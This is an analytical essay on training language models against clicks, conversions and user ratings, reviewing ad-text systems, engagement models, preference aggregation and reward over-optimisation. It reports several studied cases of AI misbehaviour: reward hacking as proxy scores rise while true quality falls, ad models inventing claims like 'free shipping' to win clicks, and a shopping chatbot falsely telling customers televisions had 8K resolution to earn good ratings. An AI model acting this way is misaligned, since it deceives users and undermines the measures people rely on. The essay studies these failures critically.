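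In practice, the effects of context may not cancel completely. Advertising platforms often steer each version of an advert towards the people most likely to respond to it, so some of the difference in clicks can come from who saw each version. Jiang and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the text.

### Why clicks stood in for purchases

Meta used clicks because purchases are too rare to measure precisely. If 3% of showings led to a click and one click in 50 led to a purchase, 2,000 showings, the fewest Meta accepted for a wording, would produce on average 60 clicks and 1.2 purchases. The typical random error would be about 8 clicks (13%) and 1.1 purchases (91%). Measuring purchases as precisely as clicks would take about 100,000 showings of each wording.

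Other teams have had the same problem. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) reports that training a system for selecting adverts directly on conversions (the actions an advertiser wants, such as purchases or sign-ups) was unstable because conversions were so sparse. Lee and colleagues also left conversions out of their results because conversion data is noisier and takes longer to arrive.

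Even clicks give unreliable labels. If two wordings have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.4%, and each is shown 2,000 times, the better one will come out ahead only about 76% of the time. With 10,000 showings each, that rises to about 95%.

### A reward model that was right 57% of the time

Meta's reward model ordered only about 57% of unseen pairs correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, found something similar at Alibaba. Their model ordered 52.3% of pairs correctly when trained on products with at most 100 views, and 57.6% when trained on products with more than 500. Noisy labels also make a reward model look worse than it is. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong, a model that picked the truly better text 64% of the time would score only 57%.

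A signal this weak can still help because training doesn't depend on any single comparison. Suppose that adverts opening with a question win 52% of the time against otherwise similar adverts. This hardly helps to predict the winner of one pair, but across 100,000 pairs the pattern would be easy to distinguish from chance. A model that learned many such small tendencies could improve the average advert while misjudging a large share of individual pairs.

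The benefit also grows with the number of texts the reward model can choose from. If its scores and the texts' true quality follow a joint normal distribution, their correlation ρ satisfies

pair accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 57% gives a correlation of 0.22 between score and quality. Picking the higher-scoring of two texts raises expected quality by only 0.12 standard deviations, but picking the top one of 100 raises it by 0.55, to a level above about 71% of the candidates. Reinforcement learning also moves a model towards texts with high scores, though it doesn't pick from a list.

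This calculation assumes that the scores stay equally informative for unusual texts, which was not always true during AdLlama's training. Jiang and colleagues report in their appendix that after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive, even though the reward kept rising. They attribute this to over-optimisation. They chose a version from before the decline using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements. The second reward model could catch errors peculiar to the first, but it was also trained on clicks, so it would probably have shared any general tendency to overrate clickbait.

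To discourage long text, Meta subtracts α × length from the usual training objective, where α is the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word). An extra token therefore improves the objective only if it raises the reward by more than α. The reward model was trained only on adverts of 100 to 1,000 characters, so its training data contained no evidence of how people respond to longer ones.

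Lee and colleagues offer a different way to use a weak reward model. They used one to guide an ordinary language model in rewriting a promotional email, then tested 40 of its texts and 10 written by people on 5.1 million recipients. The text that the reward model ranked highest came 43rd out of 50. The winner, which it had ranked 19th, had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human text's. They conclude that a weak reward model should be used to help propose candidates for a live test, not to choose the winner.

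The reward model's contribution is hard to isolate, though. Its top 30 contained five of the six texts that beat every human one, but 30 texts drawn at random would contain at least five of them about 22% of the time. Lee and colleagues didn't test AI texts written without its guidance, and 40 attempts are more likely than 10 to include an outstanding one. A check with a separate reward model gives better evidence: one round of guided rewriting raised the average score by 0.36. Three rounds raised it by only 0.16, so they used only one.

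### The AdLlama trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the second imitation model. After adjusting for advertisers' past results and other characteristics, the click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296), or roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the trial is good evidence of some improvement, but the size of that improvement is quite uncertain. Before adjustment, the difference was twice as large, at 13% (3.44% against 3.04%), which suggests that some of the larger advertisers in the AdLlama group may already have had more attractive adverts.

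Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their adverts, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, but no more adverts overall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. But Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions could raise the click-through rate even if the average wording was no better. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect of having AdLlama came from better wording. The trial compared AdLlama with another AI model, not with human writers.

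Jiang and colleagues didn't measure truthfulness, purchases or buyers' satisfaction. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on whether the extra people who click also buy. Over 10,000 showings, AdLlama would bring about 20 extra clicks on top of 310. If these people buy as often as the others, sales rise by 6.7%. If none of them buy, sales stay the same, and an advertiser who pays per click pays more for them. The paper also has no results for AdLlama on tasks other than adverts, so it doesn't show whether this tuning changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

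### What happened to the facts

Truthfulness is the most worrying omission, because an earlier Microsoft experiment showed how easily a click reward can encourage false claims. In *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write Bing search adverts from advertisers' web pages. They rewarded it for a high predicted chance of a click and for staying close to human-written adverts. They also penalised tempting phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site" if neither the advertiser's page nor the human-written advert contained them. They found these phrases by checking which words raised the click prediction most and reviewing the results by hand.

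Without the penalty, the predicted click rate rose from 0.312 to 0.357, but the share of adverts that broke the factual rules rose from 0.5% to 84%. When the adverts also took account of what the user had searched for, that share rose from 4% to 89%. Nearly every advert contained words like "official" and "free". The click predictor probably reflected a real liking for free shipping, but it could not detect whether a given shop offered it. Training models to make sales in simulated pitches has also increased misrepresentation.

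With the penalty, human judges found 94.8% of the adverts accurate, compared with 93.4% for a model that only imitated human adverts. In a live test on Bing, the tuned model brought in 1.68% more revenue and 1.31% more clicks than the comparison system. Tuning can therefore increase clicks without reducing accuracy, provided that somebody identifies the false claims likely to attract clicks and penalises them. Murakami and colleagues point out that a list of phrases will miss the same false claim when it is worded differently.

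Unlike Microsoft's unpenalised model, AdLlama had some protection against false claims, because it rewrote text that the advertiser had supplied and the advertiser had to approve the result. An advertiser would know whether a claim was false, but might still approve it if it was flattering. AdLlama's reward also had no term for accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues mention that the machine-written examples used to train its predecessor contained more invented claims than the human-written ones.

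### Learning from live tests

AdLlama learned from adverts that people had already written. Chen and colleagues instead had a model write new product titles for Alibaba's shopping platform and trained on shoppers' clicks. For each of 200,000 products, the model wrote five titles by imitating the style of five successful ones. These ran on 5% of the platform's traffic for two weeks, alongside the existing titles written by merchants or the platform. Each new title that got more clicks than the existing one formed a preference pair with it, which produced about 500,000 pairs.

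Many of these wins were luck. To reduce the effect of chance, the team ran an identical test on a second group of shoppers and gave each pair a weight:

weight = gain × confidence

The gain is 2.5 times the new title's lead in click-through rate, divided by the largest lead for that product. The confidence is 1 if the new title also won in the second group and 0.5 if it didn't. This only partly corrects for luck, since a title exactly as good as the old one that wins the first test by luck still has an even chance of winning the second and getting full weight.

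The team then trained with DPO, multiplying the loss on each pair by its weight, and tested the results on a million other products.

| Method | New title beats existing title | Change in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, no tuning | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating a successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO, all pairs equal | 56.0% | +3.48% |
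| DPO with confidence weights | 58.5% | +3.79% |
| DPO with confidence and gain weights | 60.2% | +4.76% |

The untuned model lost nearly a tenth of the clicks, so fluent writing alone was not enough. When Alibaba used the tuned system across the whole platform, it gained 1.11% in clicks and 1.02% in revenue per thousand views over human-written titles. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the gain was so much smaller than in the test, which used 5% of the traffic.

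The tuned titles tended to put a selling point first, often in brackets, such as "[IPX7 Waterproof]" for an electric toothbrush. The prompt prohibited invented prices, promotions and endorsements, but the reward did not penalise them. Chen and colleagues give no figures on accuracy.

### Rewarding conversions

The Chinese search company Baidu went a step beyond clicks. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RELATE*, trained a model to write search adverts using the predicted click-through conversion rate, which is the chance that a showing leads to a click and then to a conversion:

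conversions per showing = clicks per showing × conversions per click

Conversions are sparse for Baidu too, so the team used one network to predict both clicks and conversions, which lets the plentiful click data help predict conversions. They combined this prediction with rewards for quality, which covered length, format, relevance, correctness and legal risk. They also rewarded diversity by penalising overused phrases of two to ten words. The team trained the advert-writing model with GRPO, using five adverts for each prompt. Penalties for risky words and overused phrases applied to the tokens responsible instead of the whole advert.

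In live traffic, RELATE's adverts produced 9.19% more conversions per showing than those of an older production model. A newer model that Baidu had tuned only by imitation had already achieved a 5.25% gain over the older model, so reinforcement learning accounts for less than half of RELATE's gain. RELATE's adverts also passed Baidu's automated compliance checks more often, at 93.98%, compared with 73.0% for the older model and 82.7% for the imitation model.

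The team also added the rewards one at a time. After 150 training steps, the results were as follows.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per showing | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| + conversions | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| + diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| + relevance, correctness and risk | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
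| Same rewards, with penalties on particular tokens | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but the adverts became repetitive and their semantic quality, which includes correctness, fell sharply. The other rewards fixed these problems but removed about three quarters of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may not have been real, since the predictor could have scored odd texts too highly, and Wang, Luo and colleagues report no live test of the version trained for conversions without the later safeguards. Either way, the model still needed a separate reward for accuracy after its target changed from clicks to conversions.

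### Whose preference does each design serve?

The percentages from these systems are not directly comparable, because each company measured something different against a different baseline.

| | AdLlama | Alibaba's titles | RELATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Predicted appeal to clickers | Clicks in live tests | Predicted conversions, quality and diversity |
| Baseline | Imitation model | Human-written titles | Older production model |
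| Online result | +6.7% clicks per showing | +4.76% in the test, +1.11% at full scale | +9.19% conversions per showing |
| Check on the text | Advertiser selects it | Instruction not to invent details | Rewards for correctness and compliance |

Advertisers have the most direct say over AdLlama's text because nothing runs unless they select it, but their choices don't affect its reward. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a future version could weight click-through rates by how likely advertisers are to select a text. That reward would reflect both what advertisers like and what works on their customers, which can differ. The titles from Alibaba's system compete with the merchants' own, and Chen and colleagues describe no step where merchants approve the new titles.

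Readers influence all three designs only through their actions. Even at AdLlama's improved rate, about 97 of every 100 showings get no click, and the data don't distinguish a reader who finds the advert offensive from one who doesn't notice it. Readers who do click may regret it a second later, so a company can conclude from a click only that the wording attracted attention.

RELATE comes closest to measuring what buyers prefer, but a conversion still happens before the buyer knows whether the product is any good. Baidu's examples include adverts about weight loss, hair loss and children's short sight. One urges parents to "seize the critical window" for correcting their child's vision, and a worried parent might respond whether or not the treatment works. Refunds, complaints and repeat purchases would be better evidence of what buyers want, but none of the three papers reports them.

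The platform chooses the measure, and these designs serve its interests best. Alibaba and Microsoft both reported higher revenue, and Baidu's quality reward enforces rules the platform needs advertisers to follow. The diversity reward also has a commercial purpose, because people stop responding to adverts they see too often. The platform has reason to care if a thousand adverts use the same phrase, because it shows them all, while an individual advertiser has little reason to care.

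## Why is it hard to say what people prefer?

Clicks, conversions and return visits record what people did. Economists call preferences inferred from such records "revealed preferences" and preferences people report when asked "stated preferences." The two often differ, so a company can't just use whichever is cheaper to collect. Asking people also has problems, because their answers depend on what they know at the time and on what the product has already done to them.

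### Watching more and enjoying it less

A party guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host refills it, thinking the guest must love them. The guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model online platforms that make this kind of mistake. They assume a company that wants only to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users' behaviour.

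The model splits each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item, while system 2 looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities describe a session of, say, short videos:

- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
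- q is the chance, after each video, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video hooks system 1, so that the user watches the next one without really deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average. System 1 may then keep the user watching for another p/(1 − p) videos, which are worth nothing to system 2 and still cost W each. This gives

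videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A user who expects a negative net value doesn't open the app. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company keeps making its videos harder to stop watching without making them better.

| p | Videos watched | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

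A company that sees only session length would count the rise from 5 videos to 8 as a success, even though the user gets less than half as much value as before. Better videos could also raise the number to 8. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the user watches 8 videos and the net value is 8.

Sessions are longest at p = 5/6, when the user watches ten videos and the net value is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions always have zero net value when only p varies, because as long as the user still gains something, the company can raise p a little and lengthen the session. If p goes any higher, the user quits abruptly, as some very heavy users of social media do.

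Engagement can still be a useful measure in some cases. If gripping videos also tend to be better ones, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, then raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the session and increases its value from 5 to 6. Raising p further makes the session longer but less valuable, and the longest possible session, about 13.6 videos, is again worth nothing. Engagement can also mislead when nobody acts on impulse. If q rises to 0.9 while v falls to 1.3, the user watches 10 videos for a total value of 3. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spread a simple answer over ten messages would have the same effect.

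They suggest looking for evidence outside the session, such as how much time users wish they had spent, whether they leave when the app offers a break, and how many people open the app. Meta's breadth measure partly captures how many people open it, and would fall as people with better uses for their time stopped using a moreish app.

The model counts only the considered self, which is a debatable choice. An hour of silly videos may be what a tired person needs, and people who answer surveys sometimes describe the person they would like to be. We also can't learn from the model how often real products fall in the bad part of the table.

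### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

Some evidence comes from a study of Twitter, now called X. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged each tweet, in random order and without knowing which list it came from, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

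The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. The table compares its choices with the chronological list, in standard deviations (how much the answers about chronological tweets typically varied).

| What participants judged | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
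| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the audit doesn't support the common complaint that ranking by engagement gives people what they don't want. But the gain in stated preference was tiny, and it was negative for political tweets, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. Revealed and stated preferences therefore disagreed most about politics, where ranking also made the tweets angriest.

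Milli and colleagues then built each person a third timeline from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common. Asking people for their considered view brought the feed closer to what they wanted, which included seeing their opponents criticised.

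The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets one by one is unlike scrolling. The third timeline also came from a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. With a larger pool, people might have chosen civil tweets from the other political side.

### Judging advice before the results are in

Even a careful answer can be wrong if people give it before they see how things turn out. Someone who asks a shopping assistant about televisions can rate the conversation at once, but won't know whether the advice was good until the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how training on such early ratings affects a chatbot.

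In the simulated shop, the chatbot could see a table of prices and features for three products, but the customer could not. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid £1,000 when a suitable product was available for £800 scored 0.8.

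When Liang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings given right after the chat, the ratings rose steadily while the customers' true score fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. An early rating reflects what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by making false claims.

Their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, adds a step before the rating. A language model simulates the purchase and reveals whether the product met the customer's need, and then the simulated customer gives feedback. The chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, but not whether the television has 8K resolution. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

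They then had 200 people each use one of two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each version trained with DPO on a different one of the two kinds of feedback.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

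The ratings after the chat are so close that chance could easily explain the difference. A company that asked customers for feedback only at that point would have thought the two chatbots were equally good.

The effect is large, but the experimental setting favours the method. A bigger Llama model played the customers during training. The resulting chatbot misled real people, but the experiment does not show that training on real people's ratings would have produced it. A missing product feature is also easy to check, unlike bad career advice. Participants who didn't buy anything learned nothing more about the product, so they could not use their second rating to penalise a chatbot for putting them off a good one. Outside a simulation, good outcome data is scarce and slow to collect, which is why Meta trained its advert model on clicks instead of purchases.

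### When the product changes the person

Hindsight is most useful if the person still wants what they wanted when they asked for help. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change what people want. In its main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if his feed shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. Each day he sees them scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones.

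Suppose that a day without conspiracy theories scores 0 and that the feed shows them for ten days. The total depends on which Bob we ask:

- The original Bob scores all ten days at −100, which makes −1,000.
- Bob as he is on each day gives −100 once and then +100 nine times, which makes 800.
- The converted Bob, looking back, scores every day at +100, which makes 1,000.

A system trained to maximise Bob's satisfaction day by day would convert him whenever it planned at least three days ahead, since the gains on the second and third days outweigh the loss on the first. More data about Bob would not settle which total is right. The mathematics doesn't settle it either, because the same numbers could describe a piano teacher whose pupil hates scales at first and is later glad of them, and most people would approve of that teacher. Carroll and colleagues conclude that telling good influence from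 bad takes a moral judgement that the formal model can't supply.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count, and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Pays the system to make people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views, or push someone into a life they come to hate |
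| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people grow beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May leave almost nothing the system can do |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person, picked as the right one | Somebody has to do the picking |
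| Every version, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to get clicks are closest to the first rule. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary preference fine-tuning resembles the second, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or false confidence may already have influenced them. Meta's chatbot training, which scored each reply separately, looks more like the rule that ignores the future. But the company also compared versions in seven-day A/B tests, and choosing the winner favours whatever works over a week, including any change in what users want.

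These examples are invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but not that products often change people this way. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents. A chatbot that talks to one person every night might have more influence than a feed, but we can't tell from those experiments. The theory does establish a limit on satisfaction scores. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) puts it, a measure of satisfied preferences can't distinguish a system that respects its users from one that has shaped what they want.

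### Whose view counts

The difficulties so far concern a single person, but companies train models on the choices of many people. Kirk and colleagues argue that, in practice, deciding which qualities matter becomes deciding whose opinion matters. Companies have handled this differently. When Anthropic collected early training data on helpfulness and harmlessness, its researchers mostly let raters interpret both words for themselves. For WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web, OpenAI gave raters a video and detailed instructions so that they would judge alike. Google based its definition of safety for a chatbot on its own company principles.

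When a company gives raters detailed instructions, it decides what a word means. If it leaves the word undefined, the raters decide, and Kirk and colleagues point out that these have often been a small group of workers in the United States, so this approach may be less democratic than it looks. Meta had the same difficulty with "engaging", which its annotators often disagreed about. Kirk and colleagues expect people to agree on extreme cases, such as a chatbot that encourages violence, and to disagree mostly about the cases in between.

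Researchers must also choose how to combine raters' answers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that pooling many raters' comparisons in the usual way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose that 60 people prefer reply A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. If we ask only about A and B, A wins by 60 to 40. If everyone compares all three pairs, B wins 140 comparisons, A wins 120 and C wins 40, so a reward model fitted to this data would score B highest. Adding C, which nobody ranked first, has reversed the group's apparent preference between A and B.

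Pooling also hides how much people care. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticises preference training for treating a deep moral commitment and a passing taste as the same kind of feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most raters don't notice a certain kind of abuse, a model trained on the majority's view will probably produce it. They suggest giving more weight to the people who would be harmed, or in some cases giving them a veto. Either change might be fairer, but the reason for making it would have to come from outside the ratings.

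### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think these problems all come from the assumption that preferences are the right target for alignment. In their view, people build preferences out of values and reasons, and do so differently in different situations. Someone buying groceries can usually weigh price against quality and rank the options. The same person may not rank one career above, below or equal to another, but a reward model would still give each a number.

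They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping. For general assistants, they propose training on standards that suit the role, like those we expect a good doctor or secretary to meet. They say a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values, helps with hard choices without making them, avoids manipulating people, and refuses to harm others. They think the people affected should negotiate these standards.

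They also argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. A rater who marks one answer as more truthful is judging how well the answer meets a standard, not reporting a personal wish, so the rater's preferences serve as data about the standard.

The best reply is that if people's judgements supply both the content of a standard and the evidence that a model meets it, standards have the same difficulties as preferences. People will disagree about what a good assistant does, and their views will change, perhaps under the influence of the assistants they use. *Position* (2026), which argues against aligning AI with pooled preferences, still defends its minimum standards as what people aspire to when they reflect, which sounds very much like a considered preference. Standards can also become paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows them to override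 users' preferences in some circumstances, and somebody has to decide what those circumstances are.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that agreeing on a few norms is much easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome for everyone, and that a system that affects only its user needs no wider agreement. This seems right, but asking raters a better question helps only if they have the information to answer it. Nearly everyone accepts that a shop assistant shouldn't lie about a television, whatever they think of televisions. But the customers in Liang's experiment could not have enforced even that norm in their first rating, because they hadn't seen the product table.

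### Can anyone measure a written rule?

AI companies have begun to write standards of this kind for engagement. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is. It explains that we return to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to. Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has included a section on supporting users' ties to other people and avoiding emotional reliance on the assistant.

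Part of a rule like this is fairly easy to measure. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines a principle-specific preference as a judgement of which of two replies better follows one written principle, and argues that such judgements can be far more objective than general ones. Suppose a user types that she has to go to bed. One reply wishes her good night, and another hints at a secret she will hear if she stays. Judges given Anthropic's sentence would probably agree on which reply fits it, and a company could count how often its model writes the other kind. In that paper's experiments a language model does the judging, which makes the count cheap, but the results then also depend on what that model treats as caring.

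The rest of Anthropic's rule concerns why people come back, which can't be determined from a single reply. Two users may exchange the same messages with a chatbot every evening, one because it cheers her up and the other because she can't stop. To tell them apart, a company would need to ask them weeks later whether they were glad they had spent the time, or see who leaves when the app suggests a break, as Kleinberg and colleagues propose. Either measure would be much closer to the rule than a count of messages. Both would still be proxies, and a model trained to reduce reported regret could do so by persuading people they had nothing to regret.

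## What happens when a model is pushed too hard towards its measure?

Goodhart's law holds that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Version 12 of Meta's chat model seems to have been an example, since its reward score rose while users chatted less. A company can tell from such a failure that it has trained too far, but not where it should have stopped. Finding that point requires checking true quality throughout training, which is expensive if people do the checking.

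### The rise and the fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model was a proxy for the gold one, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for people. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

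The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the tuned model had moved from the reference model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold reward grows at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Both can depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out how many drafts correspond to each distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives:

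| Distance d | Divergence in nats | Drafts to choose from | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

At d = 4, choosing among drafts produces no net gain. Chai's chatbot, which picked from four drafts, would be at d = 0.8, well short of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The last row is beyond the range they tested.

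The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly than the best-of-n curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak rather than twice. Larger reward models gave higher peaks, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from tuning than a smaller one and peaked at nearly the same distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and that correcting for response length did not remove the fall.

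### Why true quality falls

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Choosing high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for luck:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, a reply that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Expected quality still always rises with the score, so something else must cause the gold reward to fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to how the proxy scores texts unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

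Optimising hard for a proxy does not always make replies worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour the kinds of reply that optimisation selects. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that a proxy needs to be accurate mainly among the very best replies. An average such as AdLlama's 57% of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how far a company can safely push optimisation.

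Gao and colleagues acknowledge a major limit of their design. Their gold reward stands for the choices labellers would make, so the experiment leaves out any gap between those choices and what people really want.

### When the measure leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies that gap mathematically. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. The attributes compete for a shared resource, so past some point raising one means lowering another. A machine's objective counts only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that objective as far as possible.

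Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, and add the four together. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only the first two in the objective, because wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to. Suppose that the platform starts with plenty of diversity and wellbeing, and that nothing can fall below zero:

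| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Objective | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The true total rises and falls much like Gao's gold reward, though here the objective measures revenue and engagement perfectly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the process settles, every uncounted attribute ends at its minimum. If an uncounted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a counted one. This would increase the objective, so the process could not have settled.

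The size of the loss depends on how low the minimum is. In the table, the platform ends only a little worse off than it began. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, they require that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Under these conditions, full optimisation pushes welfare below any given level if some uncounted attribute can fall far enough.

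They also prove that some remedies work:

- **Leave everything else alone.** If the machine can't change uncounted attributes, every gain in its objective is a real gain. In the example, this would prevent any progress, because diversity and wellbeing at 7 leave no room for more revenue or engagement quality.
- **Keep updating the objective.** The person regularly gives the machine a new objective made up of the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. This guarantees improvement for as long as those attributes stand out from the rest, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If it might waste things, the safest choice is to switch it off at once.
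- **Do both.** In each round, the machine trades the attribute that would gain most from extra resources against the one that would gain least, and holds the others fixed. In the example, trading revenue against diversity brings both to 5. Trading engagement quality against wellbeing then does the same, which gives the best possible total of 20.

The last two remedies require the person to know the value of additional wellbeing at each stage. But the designers left wellbeing out because they couldn't measure it.

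### Adverts and companions

The idea of a shared resource fits adverts quite well. An advert has room for only a few words, so a tempting phrase can displace an informative one. Baidu's adverts showed such a trade-off between conversions and quality. With a companion chatbot, the shared resource is the user's time, and an extra hour of chat may take time from sleep or an evening with friends.

Other assumptions of the theorem fit less well. Companies stop training long before the limit, and that matters a great deal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, while limiting its capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes. Models may also start with room to improve on everything at once, since a clearer sentence can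 both win clicks and inform the reader. The theorem also assumes that the machine can trade attributes freely, but in practice they often move together. An AI companion that made its users miserable might lose them, which would lower engagement.

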